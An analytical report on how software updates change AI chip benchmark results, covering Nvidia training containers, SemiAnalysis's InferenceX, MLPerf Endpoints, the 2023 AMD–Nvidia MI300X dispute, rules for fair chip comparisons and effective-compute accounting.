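In December 2024, NeMo reached 782 teraFLOP/s in FP8, or 39.5% of the H100's peak. Nvidia's MLPerf entry for the same model had reached about 780 in November 2023, so by this rough comparison the public framework was about a year behind. The gap was closing, as NeMo went from about 75% of the speed of the latest MLPerf entry in January to about 85% in December.

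Some of the remaining gap may come from the test's settings. Each copy of the model was split into eight pipeline stages and processed 64 texts per step. With one text per small batch and a standard schedule, each GPU would be idle for 7 of 71 time slots, or about 10% of the step. A larger batch would reduce the idle share without any new software.

A typical customer may also get less than these figures, because the runs used Nvidia's own scripts on its Eos cluster. The results serve as a reference for cloud companies to match. SemiAnalysis had earlier found that one of Google Cloud's H100 services had about 10% lower utilization than average for models of about 70 billion weights, and 15–20% lower for mixture-of-experts models.

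### Nvidia's training containers, 2025–2026

Nvidia releases its training software in containers, which package a program with the exact versions of everything it needs. It names each container after its year and month of release. Nvidia's *Performance* archive lists speeds for each release, and later Nvidia pages extend the series to June 2026.

| Container | 64 H100s, Llama 3 70B, FP8 (tokens per second per GPU) | 256 GB300s, DeepSeek-V3, FP8 (tokens per second per GPU) |
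|---|---|---|
| 25.09 | 1,619 | |
| 25.11 | 1,602 | |
| 26.02 | 1,621 | 4,612 |
| 26.02.01 | 1,639 | 4,691 |
| 26.04 | 1,633 | 4,965 |
| 26.06.01 | | 6,304 |

The GB300 gained 37% in four months, while the H100 gained about 1% in seven, and even that came with a larger batch. The H100 probably gained so little because Nvidia's engineers had moved on to Blackwell. It still had room to improve, since 1,633 tokens per second is only 37% of its FP8 peak and Nvidia's GPT-3 entry had reached about 47%.

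The GB300 became 1.27 times as fast between the April and June containers alone, which matches the combined gain from Nvidia's software in the June 2026 MLPerf round. The MLPerf improvements so seem to have reached a public container at about the same time as the results, whereas the delay for the H100 in 2024 was much longer.

They also helped other models. The table compares the April and June containers:

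| Model | GB300 speedup | GB200 speedup |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.27 | 1.18 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.29 | 1.30 |
| Qwen3 30B | 1.42 | 1.57 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| Nemotron 3 Super (FP8) | 1.05 | 1.05 |

Alibaba's Qwen3 models are mixture-of-experts models built much like DeepSeek-V3, and they gained at least as much as the MLPerf model. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models also have experts but replace most attention layers with a different kind of layer. That probably explains their smaller gains, because Nvidia had aimed its new kernels at ordinary attention and the experts.

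In these tests, NVIDIA forces the software to send each expert an equal share of the tokens. This makes every mixture-of-experts result look better, because it removes the waiting that uneven shares cause in a real run.

Users of other frameworks have seen much larger gains, but from a much lower starting point. According to Nvidia, DeepSeek-V3 training on the GB300 became about six times as fast in TorchTitan, PyTorch's own training software, and nearly ten times as fast in JAX, a framework from Google. JAX reached 1,025 teraFLOP/s per GPU after six months of improvements, so it must have started at little more than 100. It still ran at only 62% of the speed of Nvidia's own framework. Patel and Nishball had complained in 2025 that Nvidia's improvements reached PyTorch too late, and proposed a limit of one month.

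### A serving benchmark that SemiAnalysis keeps rerunning

The best record for serving outside MLPerf is a benchmark that SemiAnalysis launched in October 2025 as InferenceMAX and later renamed InferenceX. *InferenceMAX* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) describes nightly runs on hundreds of chips using vLLM, TensorRT-LLM and SGLang, another open-source serving engine. Chen, Patel and Nishball asked AMD and Nvidia for settings close to those in the companies' public guides, so the results should be closer than MLPerf's to what ordinary users get.

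Each run sends random prompts of similar length, for example about 6,500 to 8,200 tokens with answers of about 1,000 tokens, and repeats the test with different numbers of simultaneous requests. The results form a curve of throughput per GPU against speed per user. Throughput falls steeply as speed per user rises. In one configuration in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, raising each user's speed from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut throughput from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second per GPU. A software gain may be large at one speed per user and absent at another, so it has to be measured at a fixed speed.

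| Chip | Model | Engine | Period | Throughput gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | DeepSeek-R1 | TensorRT-LLM | Oct 2025 – Feb 2026 | None |
| B200 | DeepSeek-R1 | SGLang | Oct 2025 – Feb 2026 | 2x at some speeds |
| GB200 | DeepSeek-R1 | TensorRT-LLM | Just over a month, to early 2026 | 1.2x at maximum throughput |
| MI355X | DeepSeek-R1, FP4 | SGLang | Dec 2025 – Jan 2026 | Up to 2x |
| B200 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | vLLM | Apr – Jun 2026 | About 1.7x at 50 tokens per second per user |
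| MI355X | DeepSeek V4 Pro, FP8 to FP4 | SGLang | Apr – May 2026 | More than 100x |

The DeepSeek-R1 results come from *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026), which attributes the H200's flat performance to good software support from the start. The paper also reports steady gains for GPT-OSS 120B on Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips between vLLM 0.11.2 and 0.13.0, and a smaller gain from TensorRT-LLM 1.2.0.

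*DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports the V4 Pro results, with measurements starting when DeepSeek released the model. At first, much of the model ran on generic PyTorch code instead of tuned kernels, so the MI355X gave each user only one or two tokens per second, which was too slow to serve customers. The hundredfold gain mainly shows how long it took to make a new model usable on AMD's chip, and part of the gain came from the move to FP4.

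The B200's gain is a better guide to the value of updating, because vLLM ran the model well from the first day. SemiAnalysis found that the B200's throughput rose in six weeks from about 300,000 to nearly 500,000 tokens per second per megawatt of electricity supply. At SemiAnalysis's estimate of 2.17 kilowatts per GPU, that is a rise from about 650 to nearly 1,100 tokens per second per GPU. Most of the improvements that Shan and colleagues tracked went into the main versions of vLLM and SGLang, where any user could install them.

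### From an MLPerf entry to a default setting

An optimization usually starts in a fork, a developer's private copy of a library or engine. Before it reaches ordinary users, the maintainers review the code, test it on the relevant chips and merge it into the main version. It then appears in a numbered release and a public container. Users may still need to switch it on until the maintainers trust it enough to make it the default.

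More MLPerf entries now start from public code, so their speedups can reach ordinary users sooner. Red Hat counted 20 submitters that used vLLM in the April 2026 round, up from five in the previous round.

The review stage was a bottleneck for AMD. Patel and colleagues report that in February 2026 the vLLM project had no working MI355X machine, so its automatic tests did not cover the chip, and that too few AMD engineers were qualified to review changes. SemiAnalysis was therefore still testing GPT-OSS 120B on the MI355X with a tuned fork of vLLM 0.10.1 from September 2025. The current official version, 0.15.1, crashed on that chip, so users who needed working software had to stay on the older fork.

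Optimizations that work separately can also conflict. On the MI355X, four-bit arithmetic (FP4) worked reasonably well on a single server. Processing prompts and answers on separate chips also worked reasonably well in FP8. But when FP4 was combined with separate chips, the system was slower than a single server at higher speeds per user, although SemiAnalysis and AMD had both predicted from their models that it would be faster.

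New models cause delays even on Nvidia's chips, as DeepSeek V4 Pro did with TensorRT-LLM. One kernel was written for rows of 4,096 numbers per token, but V4 Pro's rows have 7,168. A check initially stopped the program with an error message, but Nvidia's engineers removed it without extending the kernel to handle the longer rows. For more than a week, the engine ran but produced corrupted output on its default settings. Users who knew about the right flag could avoid the problem by switching the kernel off. SemiAnalysis eventually wrote the fix.

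### Default and tuned speeds on the same chip

The difference between two sets of settings can be larger than the gain from several releases:

| Chip and task | Change in settings | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| MI300X, serving Llama 3.1 8B | Different matrix library, plus a tuning file | Up to 1.29 |
| Nvidia GPUs, speech recognition with Whisper | Larger batch | 1.40 |
| Nvidia GPUs, speech recognition with Whisper | Scheduling without waits between host and GPU | 1.13 |
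| 64 B200s, training GPT-OSS 120B | Experts spread over 8 GPUs, not 64 | 1.71 |
| 8 B200s, training Qwen3 30B | Four texts at a time, not one | 2.75 |

The MI300X result is the clearest comparison with a default. AMD ran the model in llama.cpp, a popular open-source engine that by default uses an older AMD library for matrix multiplication. The full 29% gain applies to prompts of 4,096 tokens. To get it, a user has to set an environment variable to select the newer library, change it for a run that finds the best kernels, and change it again to load the results. Most people who install llama.cpp will probably never do this.

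Red Hat found the Whisper gains by testing one setting at a time for its MLPerf entry. If the gains multiply, these two changes and CUDA Graphs, which added a further 6%, together made the model about 1.67 times as fast.

The B200 figures come from two Nvidia containers, 26.02 and 26.02.01, but the newer software accounts for almost none of the difference in speed. On the GB300, where the settings for these models did not change, speeds in the two containers were within 0.3% of each other. The B200 has fast links only within groups of eight GPUs. The setting that Nvidia published with the 26.02 container spread the experts over 64 GPUs, which forced tokens onto the slower network and left users about 40% below the available speed. Nvidia published this setting for its own chip, so its customers are likely to make similar mistakes.

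### Releases that were slower

Speed sometimes falls after an update. Between the 26.02.01 and 26.04 containers, the GB200's speed on Llama 3 70B in FP8 fell 5%, from 4,357 to 4,143 tokens per second per GPU, with the same listed settings. The same chip gained 7% on that model in FP4. GPT-OSS 120B also became 5% slower on the B200. Differences this small may partly be noise, but an operator who doesn't measure speed after updating could lose some and not notice.

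The MI325X lost speed on GPT-OSS 120B for another reason. Patel and colleagues report that SemiAnalysis switched from AMD's fork of vLLM to the official version, which lacked some of AMD's improvements. The switch probably still benefits users in the long run, because the official version receives everyone's improvements.

Some apparent regressions come from changes in the test. Qwen3 30B's reported throughput on eight B200s fell from 18,066 to 9,299 tokens per second per GPU between the September and November 2025 containers. In September the software could discard tokens when an expert received too many, but in November it had to process all of them, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

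### Do vendors tune for the test?

Critics of MLPerf argue that its results overstate what customers get. SemiAnalysis says participants in existing benchmarks often submit software "purpose-built for the benchmark itself". SemiAnalysis has an interest in this argument because it runs a rival benchmark, but the concern is reasonable. Although MLPerf forbids software that recognizes the test, submitters can still choose every batch size and kernel to suit the test's prompt lengths.

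TileRT, a serving engine from outside MLPerf, is an extreme example of what specialization can achieve. It compiles a whole model into a single kernel that runs continuously. Running the Chinese open model GLM-5 on eight B200s, it gave one user 494 tokens per second, 3.6 times the best result from a conventional engine in FP8. But it handled only one request at a time, required specific driver versions and supported only a few models, one of which SemiAnalysis had already dropped from its main benchmark as outdated. Even so, two Chinese companies, Xiaomi and Z.ai, use it for paid high-speed services.

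A common argument is that customers can reuse MLPerf submitters' code because the submitters publish it. Red Hat, for example, published its results and setup instructions for others to replicate. The argument is convincing for kernels and scheduling code, because the June 2026 container sped up two Qwen3 models by 29–57%, which would not have happened if Nvidia's improvements had worked only on the MLPerf test.

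This argument is less convincing for settings. A published configuration helps a customer who has the same model, chips and traffic, but the best batch size or division of experts changes with each of these. After the submission date, Red Hat's engineers made its GPT-OSS 120B entry on AMD's MI350X 20% faster offline and 24% faster in the server scenario. Customers with less time and experience will probably leave at least as much speed unused.

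Engineers tune for InferenceX as well. In the benchmark's first version, Nvidia's DeepSeek entry compiled kernels in a warm-up phase before timing began, which AMD had not realized was possible. The companies and SemiAnalysis agreed to ban warm-up and lengthen the test. Tuning for a benchmark can also benefit everyone if the work goes into public engines. According to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*, the firm's newer test, which replays coding-agent sessions, had led to more than 70 proposed changes to public software by August 2026.

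On balance, the objection applies more to the level of MLPerf scores than to their trend. InferenceX and Nvidia's containers show the same pattern as MLPerf, with large gains on new chips and new kinds of model and almost none on Hopper chips that have been on sale for years. Ordinary users may start well below the MLPerf score and still see a similar percentage gain if their model resembles the tested one and they keep their software updated.

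### MLPerf Endpoints

The newest suite, MLPerf Endpoints, comes closer to measuring what a customer experiences. The test program sends requests to a running service through an API, the interface a customer's software would use. The measured speed therefore reflects the work of distributing requests among GPUs and managing their caches.

The requests come from recorded coding sessions and office workflows with many turns. NVIDIA (2026) reports that in the longer sessions the median context, the text the model has to take into account, grows from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th. Much of this text repeats from turn to turn, so an engine that keeps the KV cache from earlier turns avoids a lot of computation. The original InferenceMAX used random prompts, so engines could not gain speed this way.

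Submitters run the service with different numbers of simultaneous requests. For each number, MLCommons publishes total throughput, average speed per user, the time within which 90% of requests receive their first token, and power. A reader can therefore compare two software versions at the same speed per user, as in InferenceX.

During the speed runs, the test compares the model's tool calls with reference answers. A separate test, SWE-bench Verified, checks whether the system can still fix real software bugs. These checks would probably have caught an error like TensorRT-LLM's corrupted output, which a test of speed alone could have missed.

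Endpoints doesn't prevent tuning by specialists. NVIDIA attributes its results partly to optimizations for particular models, including a combined kernel for DeepSeek's experts. A customer who installs the default version of the same engine may get lower performance.

Whether Endpoints shows software gains sooner depends on how often MLCommons accepts new entries. With two rounds a year, a gain that engineers achieve just after a deadline stays out of the official record for about six months. InferenceX, by contrast, recorded most of the B200's 1.7-fold gain on DeepSeek V4 Pro as it happened. MLCommons published Vera Rubin's first Endpoints results as provisional, before finishing its review. If it also publishes provisional results between rounds, readers could see a software gain within weeks, though MLCommons might later correct the results.

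There is no earlier round to compare with, and Nvidia's main comparison, on the Kimi K3 model, is between two chips. The verified GB300 results from November 2026 can serve as a baseline for measuring later software on that chip.

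## Comparing chips while their software changes

A speed ratio between two chips depends on both the hardware and the software each chip was running when it was tested. New software for either chip changes the ratio, and in some cases it has reversed the ranking within weeks or months.

### The H100 against old and new A100 results

In November 2022, Nvidia published the H100's first training results and compared them with the A100's first and latest results in *Leading MLPerf Training 2.1 with Full Stack Optimizations for AI*. The H100 was up to 6.7 times as fast as the A100 had been in its first results, but only up to 2.6 times as fast as the A100 was in its latest ones. New software had made the A100 up to 2.5 times as fast in between.

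Each "up to" figure is a maximum over several tests, so dividing one by another is meaningful only if both come from the same test. Here they very probably do. In the test where the H100 was 6.7 times as fast as the first A100 result, software had sped up the A100 by at most 2.5 times, so the H100 was at least 6.7 ÷ 2.5, or about 2.7, times as fast as the latest A100 result. Allowing for rounding, that matches the published maximum of 2.6. The test was probably BERT, which Nvidia trained on the H100 partly in FP8, a number format the A100 has no circuits for.

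A customer choosing between the two chips in November 2022 could install the newer A100 software, so the relevant figure was the H100's 2.6-fold lead. That lead also depended on the H100's own software. NVIDIA says its Transformer Engine, the library that handles FP8, made BERT training 37% faster on the same hardware. If the 2.6-fold lead was on BERT, then without the library the H100 would have been only about 1.9 times as fast as the A100.

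The first A100 results for BERT date from July 2020 and those for RetinaNet from June 2022, so the RetinaNet baseline already includes about two years of software work on the chip.

### Blackwell and Hopper on GPT-3

Nvidia's first Blackwell training results, from November 2024, also had two possible baselines. NVIDIA reports that each Blackwell GPU trained GPT-3 2.0 times as fast as an H100 did in the same round. The H100 had itself become 1.3 times as fast since June 2023, so the ratio to its first result is:

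2.0 × 1.3 = 2.6

The published figures are rounded, so the true ratio could be anywhere from 2.4 to 2.8. Nvidia advertised the 2.0 figure, although it could truthfully have advertised the larger one.

The 2.0-fold gain per GPU isn't a pure hardware ratio either, because the Blackwell system had 64 GPUs and the H100 system had 256. Nvidia says the H100 needs that many for its best speed per chip on GPT-3, while Blackwell's larger memory lets 64 GPUs run the test efficiently. Each Blackwell GPU could also draw 1,000 watts, compared with 700 for an H100, so the gain per watt of rated power was only about 1.4-fold. On the other hand, this was Blackwell's first round, while Nvidia had been tuning the H100 for GPT-3 over four rounds.

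The measured speedup depends as much on the choice of test as on the baseline. In the same round, Blackwell's speedup over the H100 ranged from 1.4 times on BERT to 2.2 times on fine-tuning Llama 2 70B.

### AMD and Nvidia argue over the MI300X

On December 6, 2023, AMD launched the MI300X with several comparisons to the H100, all from its own tests. AMD (2023) claimed that eight MI300X chips had up to 1.6 times the throughput of eight H100s on BLOOM 176B, an open language model. It also claimed a 1.4-fold advantage in response time on Llama 2 70B when handling one request at a time.

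The BLOOM test suited AMD's chip particularly well. Patel and Nishball (2023) point out in *AMD MI300 Performance* that the model takes up a bit over 350 of the 640 gigabytes of memory on eight H100s, leaving less than 290 for the KV cache. Eight MI300Xs have almost 1,200 left, so they can process much larger batches. AMD used long prompts of 1,948 tokens and short answers of 100, so each request needed a lot of cache. Patel and Nishball call the advantage real but an edge case, and consider the Llama test more realistic.

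Nvidia replied within days. NVIDIA objected that AMD had not used optimized software on the H100, and said the chip was twice as fast "if benchmarked properly". Eight H100s answered a Llama 2 request with a 2,048-token prompt and a 128-token answer in 1.7 seconds. To get this result, Nvidia changed two variables:

- The serving engine: TensorRT-LLM instead of vLLM.
- The number format: FP8 instead of 16-bit.

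The "twice as fast" figure compares Nvidia's H100 result with an H100 running AMD's settings. Nvidia's lead over the MI300X was smaller, at 47%, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Fires Back At AMD*. Nvidia did not measure an MI300X itself. It estimated the chip's speed by running AMD's H100 settings on its own server and applying AMD's claimed ratio to the result.

Nvidia also introduced a new measure, the number of requests a server can handle per second with a response limit of 2.5 seconds. The H100 server could handle more than five with batching, compared with less than one when it processed requests individually. This shows the value of batching but doesn't help compare the chips, because Nvidia gave no equivalent figure for the MI300X.

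On December 15, AMD (2023) responded by listing Nvidia's changes of engine, number format and measure, but AMD also used newer software on the MI300X. With vLLM on both chips, the MI300X's advantage rose from 1.4x to 2.1x. The H100 still ran vLLM 0.2.2, so nearly all of the increase came from AMD's side, which became about 1.5 times as fast in roughly a month. The MI300X was 1.3 times as fast as an H100 running TensorRT-LLM in 16-bit precision. Against an H100 running TensorRT-LLM in FP8, AMD claimed a lead but also called the two chips "comparable".

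Oracle later measured 1.6 seconds for the same task on the MI300X and said this replicated AMD's record. With that time and the published ratios, one can estimate how fast the MI300X was relative to the H100 for every pair of software versions:

| MI300X software (vLLM, FP16) | H100 with vLLM, FP16 | H100 with TensorRT-LLM, FP16 | H100 with TensorRT-LLM, FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
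| December 2023 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.06 |

The ratio varies threefold although the chips, the model and the request are the same in every cell. A comparison with the hardware limits explains why. With one request at a time, the chips have to read all 140 gigabytes of 16-bit weights for each of the 128 output tokens, which takes at least:

- eight H100s: 128 × 140 GB ÷ 26.8 TB per second = 0.67 seconds
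- eight MI300Xs: 128 × 140 GB ÷ 42.4 TB per second = 0.42 seconds

Based on memory bandwidth, the MI300X should be 1.6 times as fast as the H100. But AMD's ratios imply that the H100 took about 3.4 seconds with vLLM, five times the minimum set by its bandwidth, and even the improved MI300X took almost four times its own minimum. Both chips were so far from these minimums that software determined which was faster.

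Both companies had a reasonable case. AMD chose vLLM because it is popular and runs on both chips, but the same engine can be better tuned for one chip than the other. AMD ran its own build of vLLM on pre-release versions of ROCm and PyTorch, while the H100 ran an ordinary release. Nvidia's software was publicly available, so H100 owners could get the faster result right away. vLLM did not yet support FP8 on the MI300X. The FP8 column was therefore more useful to a customer in December 2023, provided the model stayed accurate enough, but the 16-bit columns come closer to comparing the hardware.

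The August 2024 MLPerf round was the first to compare the two chips under common rules, and they performed almost equally. According to TechSpot, eight MI300Xs with AMD's Turin host processor were 2% faster than eight H100s in the Llama 2 70B server scenario and 2% slower in the offline scenario. This result is well inside the range in the table, but it doesn't show who was right in December, because MLPerf uses large batches and both companies had improved their software by then.

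### When an older chip beats its successor

In April 2026, the B200 led the newer B300 by 50% on the Qwen3-VL server test, but in the offline scenario Red Hat reports that its eight B200s only matched the best B300 entry. Under the server test's response-time limits, the B200 system kept 86% of its offline throughput, while the best B300 results imply about 57%. The B300 entry's weakness was therefore in how it handled those limits, which depends heavily on software.

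Red Hat credits FP8 attention, faster kernels for the experts and for image processing, and a scheduler that runs the shortest jobs first. The scheduler matters because the test's product photos differ in resolution by up to 20 times, and a small photo can miss its deadline if it waits behind several large ones.

Between April and September, the B300 went from 0.67 times the B200's speed to 1.7 times, with no change to either chip. A buyer who treated the April result as a measure of the hardware alone would have chosen the B200, which was the slower chip by September.

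*GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (doubleAI, 2026) reports that the company's AI system, Maxwell, rewrote the software for serving DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on B200s. The new software reportedly reached three times vLLM's peak throughput and beat every GB300 run that used up to four GPUs on SemiAnalysis's agent benchmark. That limit excludes the 72-GPU racks for which Nvidia designed the GB300. The comparison also uses newer software on the B200 than on the GB300, and the same effort on the GB300 would probably restore its lead.

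How chips are counted can also change such a ratio. Some systems read prompts on one group of GPUs and generate answers on another, and the benchmark's website divides their throughput by only the number of GPUs generating answers. According to doubleAI, this makes those systems look 1.4 to 2.5 times as fast per GPU as they do when all GPUs are counted.

### Vera Rubin's tenfold lead on Kimi K3

In November 2026, Nvidia said Vera Rubin had more than ten times the GB300's throughput per watt on Kimi K3, a large open language model. The comparison comes from MLPerf Endpoints. Koparkar describes it as being at the same response speed, but the two entries differ in several ways:

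| | Vera Rubin | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 32 | 48 |
| Simultaneous requests | 1,024 | 48 |
| Requests per GPU | 32 | 1 |
| Tokens per second, whole system | 41,414 | 2,210 |
| Tokens per second per user | 50.4 | 56.2 |
| Time within which 90% of requests get a first token | 4.7 seconds | 2.3 seconds |
| Power | 100.9 kW | 60 kW |
| Tokens per second per kilowatt | 410 | 37 |
| Status | Provisional | Verified by MLCommons |

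The ratio per kilowatt is 11.1. The ratio per GPU is higher, at 28, because the Vera Rubin entry lists 2.5 times as much power for each GPU. NVIDIA calls the power figures "provisioned power" in the text and "operating power" in the footnote. Provisioned power normally means what a data center sets aside for a system, and operating power normally means what the system draws, so it is unclear which the ratio uses.

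The chips' response speeds also differed slightly. Nvidia required an average of at least 50 tokens per second per user and used one measured point for each chip. The GB300 exceeded the minimum by 12% and Vera Rubin by 1%. If the GB300 could have traded its extra speed for 12% more throughput, the ratio would have fallen to just under ten. Vera Rubin's users also waited twice as long as the GB300's for the first token.

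A much larger influence on the ratio is the 50-token requirement itself. At that speed, each token may take at most 20 milliseconds. Suppose a pass through the model produces one token per request, with these invented times:

- Older chip: 18 ms plus 0.5 ms per request, so 4 requests fit into 20 ms.
- Newer chip, twice as fast in every respect: 9 ms plus 0.25 ms per request, so 44 requests fit.

A chip that is twice as fast serves 11 times as many users, because the older chip uses nearly all the allowed time before it adds any users. A software update that made the older chip only 1.1 times as fast would let it serve 8 users instead of 4, reducing the ratio from 11 to 5.5.

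The GB300 appears to be in a similar position on Kimi K3, with only one request per GPU. Its limitation and the tenfold gain matter to an operator who promises users 50 tokens per second, but the gain is probably much smaller for one who can accept slower answers.

Vera Rubin's results vary widely with the number of simultaneous requests. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) cites 804 tokens per second with five requests and 48,929 tokens per second with 1,536 requests. At the higher load, each user got only 31.9 tokens per second and could wait more than nine seconds for the first token.

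Nvidia's other comparisons of the same two chip generations vary just as widely:

| Comparison (2026) | Measure | Vera Rubin relative to GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 offline, September | Per GPU | 1.75 |
| MLPerf Training, November | Per GPU | up to 2 |
| MLPerf Inference, September | Throughput | up to 3.7 |
| Three models in MLPerf Endpoints, November | Per kilowatt | 5 to 10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro coding sessions, August | Per megawatt | up to 30 |

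The first ratio follows from the totals NVIDIA lists for 72 Vera Rubin GPUs and 288 GB300 GPUs. NVIDIA measured the last ratio itself, and SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed it when *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reported it. The new chip is about twice as fast per GPU in training and offline serving, which have no response-time limits. The larger ratios come from serving agents, where users need quick answers and long contexts fill the memory.

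The Kimi K3 ratio may also change as MLCommons reviews the Vera Rubin entry. Nvidia credits its Endpoints results to new hardware and new serving techniques, such as reusing the cache between turns and sending each request to the GPU that already holds its context. It doesn't say how much each contributed, or how much the same techniques would still improve the GB300's performance.

### Four rules for a fair comparison

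Different rules for choosing the baseline can give very different ratios for the same pair of chips. For the H100 and the A100, if the 2022 maxima are indeed from BERT, the ratios are:

| Rule | Results compared | H100 relative to A100 |
|---|---|---|
| Same date | Both from November 2022 | 2.6 |
| Same time since launch | First result of each | 6.7 |
| Best result ever | H100 in June 2023, A100 in November 2022 | about 3.0 |
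| Peak specification | 989 and 312 teraFLOP/s (16-bit) | 3.2 |

The third ratio is 2.6 multiplied by 1.17, the H100's speedup from software on BERT by June 2023. This calculation assumes that the A100's performance had stopped improving, and later H100 results could raise the ratio.

A same-date comparison suits a buyer, who can only use software that exists. It includes every current weakness of each chip, such as a missing kernel or a poor scheduler. But it undervalues new chips and goes out of date quickly, as the B300 showed. MLCommons (2026) says that new models arrive so fast that six-month benchmark cycles "feel like geological time". Continuously updated tests such as InferenceX help. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that InferenceX had grown to more than 1,000 chips by August 2026.

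The buyer should also match the model, number format and response speed to the intended use. The Decoder notes that each chip maker highlights the scenarios where its products do best. Someone who will keep the chips for several years has another reason to look beyond today's ratio, because a newly released chip usually gains more from future software than one that has been on sale for years.

Comparing chips at the same age after launch gives each one equal time to mature, but the newer chip inherits most of the software that engineers wrote for its predecessor. The 6.7-fold figure includes about 2.5-fold progress that came only after the A100's launch but that the H100 could use from the start. Launch dates are also a poor guide to the age of the software, as the MI300X's late MLPerf debut shows. And MLPerf replaces its tests so often that two chips rarely have results on the same test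 at the same age. Comparing chips this way is useful mainly for studying how good each product was when it was new.

For a hardware historian, each chip's best result is the better measure, because it comes closest to what the chip can do. It also reduces the influence of a single weak entry. The comparison works only if the chips' software has stopped improving, the results are for the same model, and any difference in number format is noted. Even then, it favors chips whose software more engineers worked on. An AMD chip's best score may be further below what the hardware can do than an Nvidia chip's because fewer people worked on its software.

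Peak specifications don't depend on software. They are available at launch, cover chips that never enter MLPerf and stay the same after the sale. This suits regulators, who need a threshold that companies can check in advance, and export rules already use peak performance to set one. A benchmark score would be a worse legal limit because a software update could push a chip over it, or a company could stay under it by publishing a poorly tuned result.

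Peak figures can be far from real performance. Patel and Nishball give the MI300X 30% more FP8 arithmetic per second than the H100, but at launch it reached less than 30% of its peak in training, while Nvidia's chips often reached 40%. The two differences roughly cancel out (1.3 × 30 ÷ 40 ≈ 1.0), and AMD's training speed was about equal to Nvidia's. Peak arithmetic also leaves out memory and the links between chips. Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* presents an index that includes both. According to Nexithon Technologies, the index rates a GB300 as equal to about 25 H100s for serving agents, although the GB300's 8-bit peak is only 2.5 times as high. It also rates a GPU in a 72-GPU GB300 rack at 1.9 times one in an eight-GPU B300 server, although both use the same generation of silicon.

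A regulator concerned with serving could therefore add limits on memory bandwidth and link speed, which are also fixed specifications. The index would be harder to write into law because its ratios depend on which workloads its designers choose to model.

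## Counting effective compute over time

Faster software lets the world's existing AI chips do more work, so it matters to anyone who tracks how much computing goes into AI. Researchers often measure this as effective compute, which adjusts the arithmetic performed for improvements in training methods. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines it as training compute multiplied by the gain in compute efficiency. With training compute split into its parts, the formula is:

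effective compute = chips × peak FLOP/s × utilization × time × algorithmic efficiency

The first four factors give the number of FLOP performed. Algorithmic efficiency is the FLOP that a base-year method would need to reach a given model quality, divided by the FLOP that the new method needs. If a run performs 10²⁵ FLOP with a method twice as efficient as the base-year one, its effective compute is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

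### Which factor each speedup raises

| Change | Factor | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Better kernels | Utilization | FlashAttention-2 on the A100 |
| Less waiting | Utilization | CUDA Graphs, overlapped communication |
| Smaller number format | Peak FLOP/s | FP8 to FP4 on Blackwell |
| Less arithmetic for the same quality | Algorithmic efficiency | HPE's shorter warm-up and smaller batch |

Switching to a smaller number format usually changes both the usable peak throughput and the utilization. When Nvidia moved Llama 3.1 405B training on the GB200 from FP8 to FP4, the usable peak doubled but utilization fell from 39% to 28%, for an overall speedup of about 1.4 times (2 × 28 ÷ 39).

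HPE got a ninefold speedup on the same machine from new settings, probably because the model needed far fewer examples to reach the target. The chips did not calculate nine times as fast, so a speedup on the same machine is not always a gain in utilization.

### Multi-token prediction, pruning and other hard cases

Multi-token prediction, in which a chip drafts several tokens and checks them in one pass, raises the arithmetic per answer. In the earlier example, the full model processes four tokens to produce 2.95. If the pass takes no longer than before, there are two consistent ways to record this:

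- Count only accepted tokens as useful. Utilization rises 2.95-fold and algorithmic efficiency stays the same.
- Count all the arithmetic. Utilization rises fourfold and algorithmic efficiency falls to 2.95 ÷ 4, or 0.74.

Both give a total gain of 2.95. An analyst who mixes them, multiplying a fourfold rise in utilization by a 2.95-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency, gets 11.8.

The same question arises in training with FlashAttention, which performs extra FLOP to save time. If utilization counts only useful arithmetic, the whole speedup is a gain in utilization.

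Pruning removes weights from a finished model. The smaller model needs less arithmetic for each token, so the gain counts as algorithmic efficiency if the answers are as good as before, which is hard to check. Nvidia's pruned Llama 2 70B was 33% faster but wrote shorter answers. If the software sets weights to zero instead of removing them, and the chip can skip zeros, an analyst could instead record the gain as higher peak performance, as chip makers do when they print the doubled figure on a specification sheet. Including it under algorithmic efficiency as well would count it twice.

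Some changes raise one factor and lower another. A mixture-of-experts model needs less arithmetic for a given quality, but sending its tokens between chips tends to reduce utilization. Comparing FLOP alone therefore overstates the benefit to someone who pays for chip time.

### Ten thousand H100s for one year

Suppose a company trains models on 10,000 H100s for a full year. With Nvidia's June 2023 software, each chip does 712 teraFLOP/s of useful work, as in the GPT-3 test on 512 chips:

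10,000 × 712 × 10¹² × 31.5 million seconds = 2.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP

With the June 2024 software, which was 27% faster, the same chips perform 2.85 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The company would have needed another 2,700 H100s to match that with the old software.

The example somewhat overstates the gain. Between November 2023 and June 2024, Nvidia's record runs on more than 10,000 H100s sped up only about half as much as its 512-chip runs. Improvements also arrive gradually, and if speed rose steadily from the old level to the new one during the year, the year's total would be about 13% higher.

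Three common ways of counting AI activity give different results for this company:

| Count | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents owned | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Training FLOP, if the company trains for the full year | 2.25 × 10²⁶ | 2.85 × 10²⁶ |
| Training FLOP, if it trains the same model | 2.25 × 10²⁶ | 2.25 × 10²⁶, in 287 days |
| Tokens served, if serving speeds up equally | 100 | 127 |

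Software speedups do not change a count of H100-equivalents. They raise a FLOP count only if the company uses them for a larger training run. If it trains the same model and finishes 78 days early, the benefit is lower costs or whatever it does with the freed chips.

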